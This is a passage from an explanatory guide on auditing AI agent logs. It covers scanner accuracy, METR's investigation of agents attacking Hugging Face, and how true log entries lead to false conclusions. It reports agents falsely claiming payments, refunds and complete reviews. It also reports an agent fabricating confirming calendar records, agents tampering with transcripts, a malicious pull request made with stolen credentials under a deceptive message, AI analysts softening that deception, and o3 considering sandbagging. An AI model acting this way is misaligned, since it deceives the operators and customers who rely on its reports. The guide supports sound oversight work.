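Dubois and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting whether an agent refused at all, and 99.0% accuracy across the four categories, on 400 samples. Operators shouldn't expect scores this high on logs where the behaviour is rarer or harder to define. The guide is also unclear about which model the scanner used, naming both GPT-5 and Sonnet 4. It gives the validation set as 25% of the dataset, but 400 is about 32% of the 1,247 transcripts it describes. A single researcher made the labels, which the guide justifies by calling refusals relatively objective.

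Long transcripts can lower precision further. If a transcript doesn't fit into the model's context, Inspect Scout splits it into segments and scans each separately. One setting flags the whole transcript if any segment is flagged. If the 95% specificity applied to each of five segments independently, a harmless transcript would have a 23% chance of a false alarm (1 − 0.95⁵). Splitting can also make the scanner miss a case. If L5 is at the end of one segment and L6 is at the start of the next, neither segment contains both the timeout and the claim that the payment went through.

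Recall is harder to measure than precision because the missed cases are among the transcripts nobody has opened. Dubois and colleagues advise operators to sample transcripts that the scanner did not flag. In the example, only 2 of the 933 unflagged transcripts contain an unsupported refund, so someone who reads 100 at random has only about a 20% chance of finding at least one. Operators can instead test the scanner on runs where the answer is known. If it finds 18 of 20 known cases, the best estimate of its recall is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%.

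### AI analysts in the Hugging Face investigation

In the METR investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, the three investigators delegated most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, often with several levels of sub-agents. They used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is roughly $300 for each of the approximately 1,300 transcripts, although some of the credits went on other work, such as analysing the message board. OpenAI also raised their usage limit for the model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

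The main method was twelve searches through all the transcripts, each for a different behaviour. A model read the transcripts in stretches that fitted into its context, and had to list the entries in each stretch that showed the behaviour, with an explanation and an importance rating from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, and wrote reports. The findings began as references to single entries, but the agents' analysis ran to well over a thousand pages, and the investigators found even samples of it hard to check. Many entries made no sense without much of the surrounding text.

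METR reports several errors:

- An agent that prepared an early draft of a figure missed a large amount of data, and the investigators didn't notice for some time.
- Another agent invented a number of differences between two sets of transcripts.
- An early search for deception did not pick up the falsified tool output. The later search that did still missed a case by the agent that had founded the message board.
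- A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten results, of which only three to six were real. Its precision was therefore between 30% and 60%.

The results also depended on how the behaviour was defined. A strict search found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Looser searches, which included some other ways of deceiving the scoring program, put the figure at about 50%. A reader needs the definition to interpret either figure.

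The investigators also suspected that GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis was biased, as it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change to Hugging Face under an innocent description. The AI analyst did not clearly identify this as malicious and deceptive, and a second AI analyst then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. About 5% of the agents in the attack were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR couldn't rule out that the model had lied in some of its analysis, though METR found no specific case.

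METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. It also says that a similar investigation in the time available would have been "completely infeasible" without AI. An operator with millions of tokens to read after an incident often has to choose between an AI analysis with known weaknesses and no analysis of most of the log. Citations can make the AI analysis safer, but they help more with some kinds of error than with others.

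### Which errors a citation would expose

| Error | Would a line-level citation expose it? | A check that could |
|---|---|---|
| Invented content | Yes, if the entry doesn't exist or the quotation doesn't match | The mechanical checks |
| Invented differences between datasets | Sometimes | Counts from both datasets under the same definition |
| Data missing from a figure | No | A comparison of the number of entries in the figure and in the source |
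| Missed cases | No | Known cases, a second method, a sample of unflagged runs |
| A malicious act described too kindly | Only if someone reads the entry | A person who reads it with its context |

A claim that two datasets differ needs more than one citation from each. Suppose an AI analyst says that agents in the second dataset checked payments more carefully. It could cite a careful run from the second dataset and a careless one from the first, and both quotations could be accurate even if the two datasets had the same share of careful runs. Transluce warns that a language model asked to compare two transcripts is likely to produce a difference even if it isn't valid. It recommends having the model assess each transcript separately and then comparing the results. Each assessment can include its own citation, and a program can count the results.

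Checking citations against the log raises precision but can't recover missed cases. If 30 of the 49 false alarms in the earlier example quoted text that isn't in the log, a program could discard them automatically, raising precision from 27% to 49% (18 / 37). The program still wouldn't catch the two missed refunds, because there is no finding to check. A report can therefore omit the most important event in the log even when all its citations are correct.

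An operator can reduce this risk by running different kinds of scanner on the same logs. For the refunds, a pattern search could list every run with a failed payment lookup followed by a refund, while a language model looks for unsupported claims of payment. Dubois and colleagues recommend that people read the cases where such methods disagree. If both methods miss the same run, no disagreement will reveal it, so the shop still needs to check known cases and samples of unflagged runs.

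A finding that something did not happen has no log entry to cite, so it should cite the search instead. The shop could write: "No unsupported refunds found in runs 1 to 1,000; scanner version 3; 988 runs scanned completely, 12 failed; 18 of 20 known cases detected." An auditor could then examine the 12 runs that were not completely scanned and judge how reliable the negative result is.

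## When the citation is correct and the conclusion is wrong

Suppose a reviewer at the shop reports that the refund for order 4417 is complete and cites L8, "HTTP 200". The citation passes every mechanical check because L8 exists, the quotation matches, and the entry comes from the right run and tool. But the body of the same reply contains "queued", so the refund was still waiting.

A cited entry supports a claim if, read in context, it makes the claim true or likely. L8 supports the claim that a server accepted the refund request. If nearly all queued refunds go through, L8 also makes it likely that the customer will eventually get the money. But it counts against the claim that the refund was already complete.

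*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health information from AI, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. L8 is adequate for telling a customer that the shop has requested the refund, but an email that says "Your refund has been paid" needs the payment provider's own record.

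### Seven faulty inferences

The table lists seven ways to draw a false conclusion from a true entry. It adds the policy text, the complaint, the second refund and the other run to the example.

| Inference | Log fragment | Wrong conclusion | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted taken for succeeded | L7: issue_refund for 128.40 | The shop has refunded 128.40 | L8, "queued" |
| Returned taken for used | Tool result: "No refund without a payment reference" | The agent applied the refund policy | The empty payment reference in L3, followed by the refund call in L7 |
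| Stated taken for true | L6: "Payment confirmed, 128.40." | The customer paid | L5, the timeout |
| Not logged taken for not done | L7 is the only refund call | The customer got at most one refund | The payment provider's records, which show two |
| Earlier taken for cause | A complaint arrives at 14:01, and the refund call follows at 14:02 | The complaint led to the refund | The context saved before the refund call, which doesn't contain the complaint |
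| One run taken for a general rate | L4, the payment lookup, comes before L7 | The agent looks up the payment before every refund | Another run with a refund call and no lookup |
| Quotation stripped of context | L1: "order 4417 was paid" | Somebody had established that the order was paid | The words just before the quotation, "Check whether" |

The first error often involves a claim of success. In the customer-service tests that Advani analysed, one airline agent told the customer that it had updated the reservation and processed a $686 refund, but the database had no record of either. In a second set of tests, with apps for email, payments and shopping, a typical sign of false success was a run full of read-only calls followed by a claim of completion. A reviewer can therefore start by checking whether the run contains any call that could have made the claimed change. In the refund run,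 issue_refund can move money, so the reviewer then has to look for the outcome.

An agent can also create records that seem to confirm its own false statement. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that was booking flights. It clicked on the page and wrote "Perfect!" without taking the snapshot that would have shown the result. It then created two real calendar events with flight numbers and the status "confirmed", and told the user that the booking was complete. A reviewer who opened the calendar would find entries that match the agent's claim because the agent wrote them.

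A file name in a log can also suggest that an agent read more than it did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 recent models to review sets of files that fitted easily into their contexts. A program counted a file as touched if even one line unique to that file had reached the model. Even by this generous standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the final report was misleading. Most of these reports claimed a complete review, and the others didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file. A language model judged the wording of the reports, but the file counts came directly from the transcripts.

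A missing entry is weaker evidence when the record is less complete, and final reports are often very incomplete. In 62 runs described in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), agents ran code that researchers had planted as a security test. The agent expressed awareness of a risk at some point in 46 of those runs (74%), but only 13 of the final reports (21%) mentioned the security issue, so an operator who read only those reports would have missed most of the incidents.

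Patterns across many runs can mislead too, especially about causes. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, recommend starting with a risk ratio, which compares how often an outcome occurs with and without a certain behaviour. They warn against causal claims without an experiment or something close to one. Suppose the shop counts wrong refunds in 1,000 runs:

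| Payment method | Lookup timed out | Lookup worked |
|---|---|---|
| Bank transfer | 36 of 150 (24%) | 12 of 50 (24%) |
| Card | 2 of 50 (4%) | 30 of 750 (4%) |
| All orders | 38 of 200 (19%) | 42 of 800 (5.3%) |

risk ratio = P(wrong refund given timeout) / P(wrong refund given no timeout) = 0.19 / 0.0525 ≈ 3.6

Wrong refunds are 3.6 times as common after a timeout, but timeouts make no difference within each payment method. The pattern appears in the totals because bank transfers have both slower lookups and more wrong refunds. The shop might wrongly blame the timeouts even if every log line behind the 3.6 figure is accurate.

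Quotations lose their context most easily when one agent passes material to another. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied research systems in which some agents search the web and others write the report. In two of the systems, the full source did not support 3.8% and 6.4% of the passages that a search agent had copied from it. When one system's search agent summarised several documents together, 62% of the sampled sentences contained an unsupported statement or a citation mistake. The other system's search agent summarised one document at a time, and 0.9% of its sentences had such faults. These percentages are approximate because they come from an automated judge, which matched human annotators' labels for 76% of 50 sentences. The operator should still trace a claim to the original entry rather than to another agent's summary of it.

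### The pull-request case

A pull request is a proposal to change the code in a shared project, and a commit message is the short description programmers attach to each change. An agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to one of Hugging Face's private projects. It submitted the change as a draft pull request with a bland and inaccurate commit message.

The AI analyst that wrote up the episode for the METR and Redwood investigators described real events but did not clearly say that the agent was acting maliciously and deceptively. METR considers the analysis substantially misleading because of this omission. Checking the citations would not have revealed the problem, because an account like this can quote the commit message correctly and cite the right entry. A reviewer has to compare the message with the change it describes to see the deception.

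A second AI analyst then softened the account further. It said the first might have overstated the problem, because the agent had approval from "the board" and may have had the project owner's approval as far as it knew. The board was the message board, so the approval came from other agents, who had no authority over Hugging Face's code. A log entry recording their approval is evidence that they agreed to the plan, but not that anyone had authorised it. The owner's approval was only a possibility, so a reviewer should ask for the entry that records it.

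METR did not see either analyst plainly lie and has no specific evidence that either understated the deception on purpose. But GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, so a second instance reading the same transcript is a weak check on the first.

### How often citations fail to support their claims

Researchers have measured this failure mostly in scientific articles and AI-written research reports, which cite documents rather than logs. A web page may be long and may have changed since the agent read it, whereas a log entry is usually short and should stay fixed. But a log entry often depends more on the entries around it, as L6 does on L5. The rates below don't predict how often citations of log lines will fail, but they show that a valid link to a relevant source is weak evidence that the source supports the claim.

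People make these errors too. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) combined 46 studies that checked about 32,000 quotations, meaning statements that a medical text attributes to a source. They estimate that 16.9% were wrong to some degree and that 8.0% seriously misrepresented the source. One of the smaller errors was a reference to "42 patients" where the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. They found no improvement over the decades the studies cover.

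The measured rate of quotation errors depends on how researchers count quotations. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) put the rate at 25.4%. Jergas and Baethge later recalculated it from the same 28 studies, this time allowing for authors often quoting one reference several times, and got 17.0%. The rate fell because the denominator was larger, so anyone comparing the two published figures could wrongly conclude that medical authors had become more careful.

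*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found that the citation accuracy of AI research systems ranged from 40% to 80%. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the cited pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported the facts they were cited for in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model.

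When Onweller and colleagues allowed more research by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of facts supported by the citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant, so a reader who judged the reports by whether their citations looked right would not have noticed the decline.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports more favourable figures from another evaluation, which put support at 78% for OpenAI's research agent and 94% for Claude with web search. Part of the gap may come from the scoring rules. Onweller and colleagues counted a fact as unsupported if the judge, a language model, was uncertain. They also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, which may include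 statements the writer didn't mean it to cover. But favourable figures can also be too high, because the systems invented 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited, and tests of support may assume that every address is real.

It is easy to miss that a source supports only part of a sentence. *ReportBench* (2025) describes a report in which OpenAI's research agent credited a training method to "Kulkarni et al." The cited paper did describe the method, but it had no author named Kulkarni. A reviewer who checked only the description of the method would have accepted the whole sentence. Each part of a claim about a log also needs its own check, since L3 supports the amount in L6 but nothing else in L6.

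### Support and actual basis

A citation can support a claim even if the agent reached the claim some other way. Suppose the refund agent had repeated the payment lookup after L10, received a valid payment record, and cited it in its final report. The record would support "Order was paid", but it could not have been the basis for the refund in L7, because the agent requested the refund before receiving the record.

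*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) introduced this distinction for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. In the paper, a citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the answer causally depended on the document. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" from its training data and then cite a retrieved document that supports the answer. The citation is correct but not faithful, because the model would have given the same answer without the document. Researchers call this post-rationalization.

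Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested for post-rationalization in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They had a model answer a question from five passages, copied four words from its answer into a passage it hadn't cited, and asked again. In one case, the model said that Heath Ledger played the Joker and correctly cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman TV episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article was still available.

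On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citation moved to the altered passage in 9% to 15% of cases. On a fourth set, drawn from the web, it moved in 3%. The models were small by current standards. The planted words also repeated part of the claim, so the altered passage arguably gave it a little support. The result shows that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but not what each original answer was based on.

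Khan and Bhuyan also show why a raw rate needs a comparison:

effect of planting = P(cites the passage given planted words) − P(cites the passage given no planted words)

In one version of the test, the researchers planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. Without the planted words, the model cited the passage in 100% of cases, because the researchers had selected passages that it already cited. With the planted words, 79% to 90% of its new answers cited the passage somewhere. Someone who saw only the second figure would have concluded that the model cited the passage more often with the planted words, when it cited it less often.

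The property the operator needs depends on the question. To settle whether a customer is owed money, the shop needs an entry or outside record that supports the claim, whatever the agent relied on. To prevent the next unsupported refund, it needs to know what the agent relied on. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) criticizes research agents for leaving no trace that links their claims to evidence through explicit steps. A log that preserves the order of entries can at least rule out any record that arrived too late for the agent to have used it. It can't show which of the earlier entries the agent relied on, so the operator needs a counterfactual test for that.

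### Correct scores and false conclusions

Operators often choose an agent by its score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. The score may be an accurate count of passed tasks and still mislead a buyer. Kirgis and colleagues argue that this is why evaluators need to examine logs as well as results. A buyer who relies on a score assumes that it reflects what the agent can do, that this ability will carry over to real work, and that the agent will act safely. Each assumption can fail:

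| Conclusion from the score | What researchers found |
|---|---|
| The agent can do the task | Hacking agents found the answers in online write-ups, and coding agents read a later version of the code that already contained the fix |
| The agent can't do the task | A scoring error understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%, and scorers counted refusals as failures |
| The agent's work will be useful | Maintainers would not have accepted about half of the code changes that passed a benchmark's tests |
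| The agent is safe to use | Some customer-service agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount |

Maintainers can judge finished code without a record of the run, so that example is weaker support for the argument. A log is much more useful for discovering that an agent copied an answer, since a copied answer would look the same as one the agent worked out itself.

Kirgis and colleagues examined one benchmark closely. τ-Bench Airline has 50 tasks in which an agent serves a simulated airline customer under a written policy. Its usual score, pass^5, estimates the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task five times in a row. If the agent succeeded in *c* of *n* runs, the estimate for that task is

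pass^5 = C(c, 5) / C(n, 5)

where C(*n*, 5) is the number of ways to choose five runs from *n*. The benchmark averages this over all tasks. The measure is strict. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has only a 33% chance of succeeding five times in a row (0.8⁵), so a buyer who had watched one good run might expect far too much of it.

The logs showed faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had expected answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without these tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the models averaged about 1.6% on the faulty half. However, the search had started with tasks that agents almost never passed, and dropping the hardest tasks raises any average. The higher figure is fairer only if the dropped tasks were faulty. The researchers checked this by hand, and an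 earlier review by another team had flagged 20 of the same 25.

In 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the policy. Two older models, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often, granting credits, refunds or upgrades it should have refused.

Kirgis and colleagues answer three possible objections, one of which is that better benchmarks would make log analysis unnecessary. They reply that designers can't foresee every shortcut, particularly as agents become more capable and tasks longer. This reply is convincing within its limited scope, because someone has to discover a new shortcut before a designer can block it.

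A benchmark is meant to predict behaviour elsewhere, and a shortcut that wins on it may stop working after a small change in the software. That is a reason to check how an agent won, though others may hold that only outcomes matter. Some risks also do not affect the outcome. OpenAI's o3 once considered deliberately underperforming in a test before it answered honestly, and its score would have been the same if the thought had never appeared in its reasoning text.

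The most practical objection is that long logs require AI judges, which are expensive and can make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues respond that looking for one defined behaviour is much easier than carrying out the task, and that reading a few logs closely is more useful than extra runs. Their results support this only in part. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 of the 25 faulty tasks, but 9 of its 33 flags (about 27%) were wrong. GPT-5 found 23, but 12 of its 35 flags (about 34%) were wrong, so a person still had to check both models' flags. The judges also read customer-service conversations, whereas the transcripts in METR's investigation were extremely long.

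Advani cites a study in which agents broke procedure in 27% to 78% of their reported successes on a customer-service benchmark. An agent can skip a required check and still reach the right result, as the refund agent would have done if the customer had paid.

### A review procedure

A reviewer can test a claim and its citation in four steps.

1. Restate the claim in the log's own terms. Say which system or agent reported what, and use the words of the entry. If this makes the claim weaker, the weaker version is the one that the entry supports.
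2. List the ways in which the line could be true and the claim false. The seven inferences serve as a checklist. It helps to write the list before searching, because a reviewer who has already found a supportive line may stop looking.
3. Search for each possibility, before and after the cited entry and, for general claims, in other runs. Note which searches found nothing.
4. Look for a second record that the agent didn't write and couldn't change.

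In the security tests with planted code, the code was meant to leave a marker file when it ran, but some agents deleted or overwrote the file. Another agent never ran the code and wrote its own report to the same location. Someone who checked only the files left after a run could therefore wrongly conclude that the code had run, or that it hadn't. The researchers used independent histories of every change to the files, which also showed that some final reports had falsely denied running the code. Operators should likewise prefer a record of changes over a snapshot of the final state.

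The table applies the procedure to the three claims in L11.

| Claim | In the log's own terms | How the lines could be true and the claim false | What the search finds | Second record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Order was paid" | The agent wrote "Payment confirmed" after a lookup timed out | The agent guessed, or the customer paid a different amount | An empty payment reference in L3, a timeout in L5 and no other lookup | The provider's payment record for order 4417 |
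| "Refund completed" | A server answered the refund request with HTTP 200 and "queued" | The refund is still waiting, the provider rejected it, or it went to the wrong payment | No later status, only the agent's own statement in L9 | The provider's refund record, with amount, recipient and current state |
| "Customer informed" | A server accepted an email that said "Your refund has been paid." | The address was wrong, delivery failed, or the email was untrue | No address and no delivery report, while L8 contradicts the email | A delivery record, or a reply from the customer |

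The log doesn't support the claim "Order was paid". If the provider's record shows a payment of 128.40, the shop can accept the claim and cite that record, even though the agent was guessing.

Instead of "Refund completed", the reviewer can report that the agent requested a refund and a server queued it. If the provider's record later shows that the refund was paid, the shop can say so, but "completed" was still unsupported when the agent wrote L11.

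"Customer informed" needs two checks, one for delivery and one for content. A delivery record would prove that the email arrived, but when the agent sent it, no record supported what it said about the refund. If the provider's record shows that the refund is still pending or has failed, the shop should send the customer a correction.
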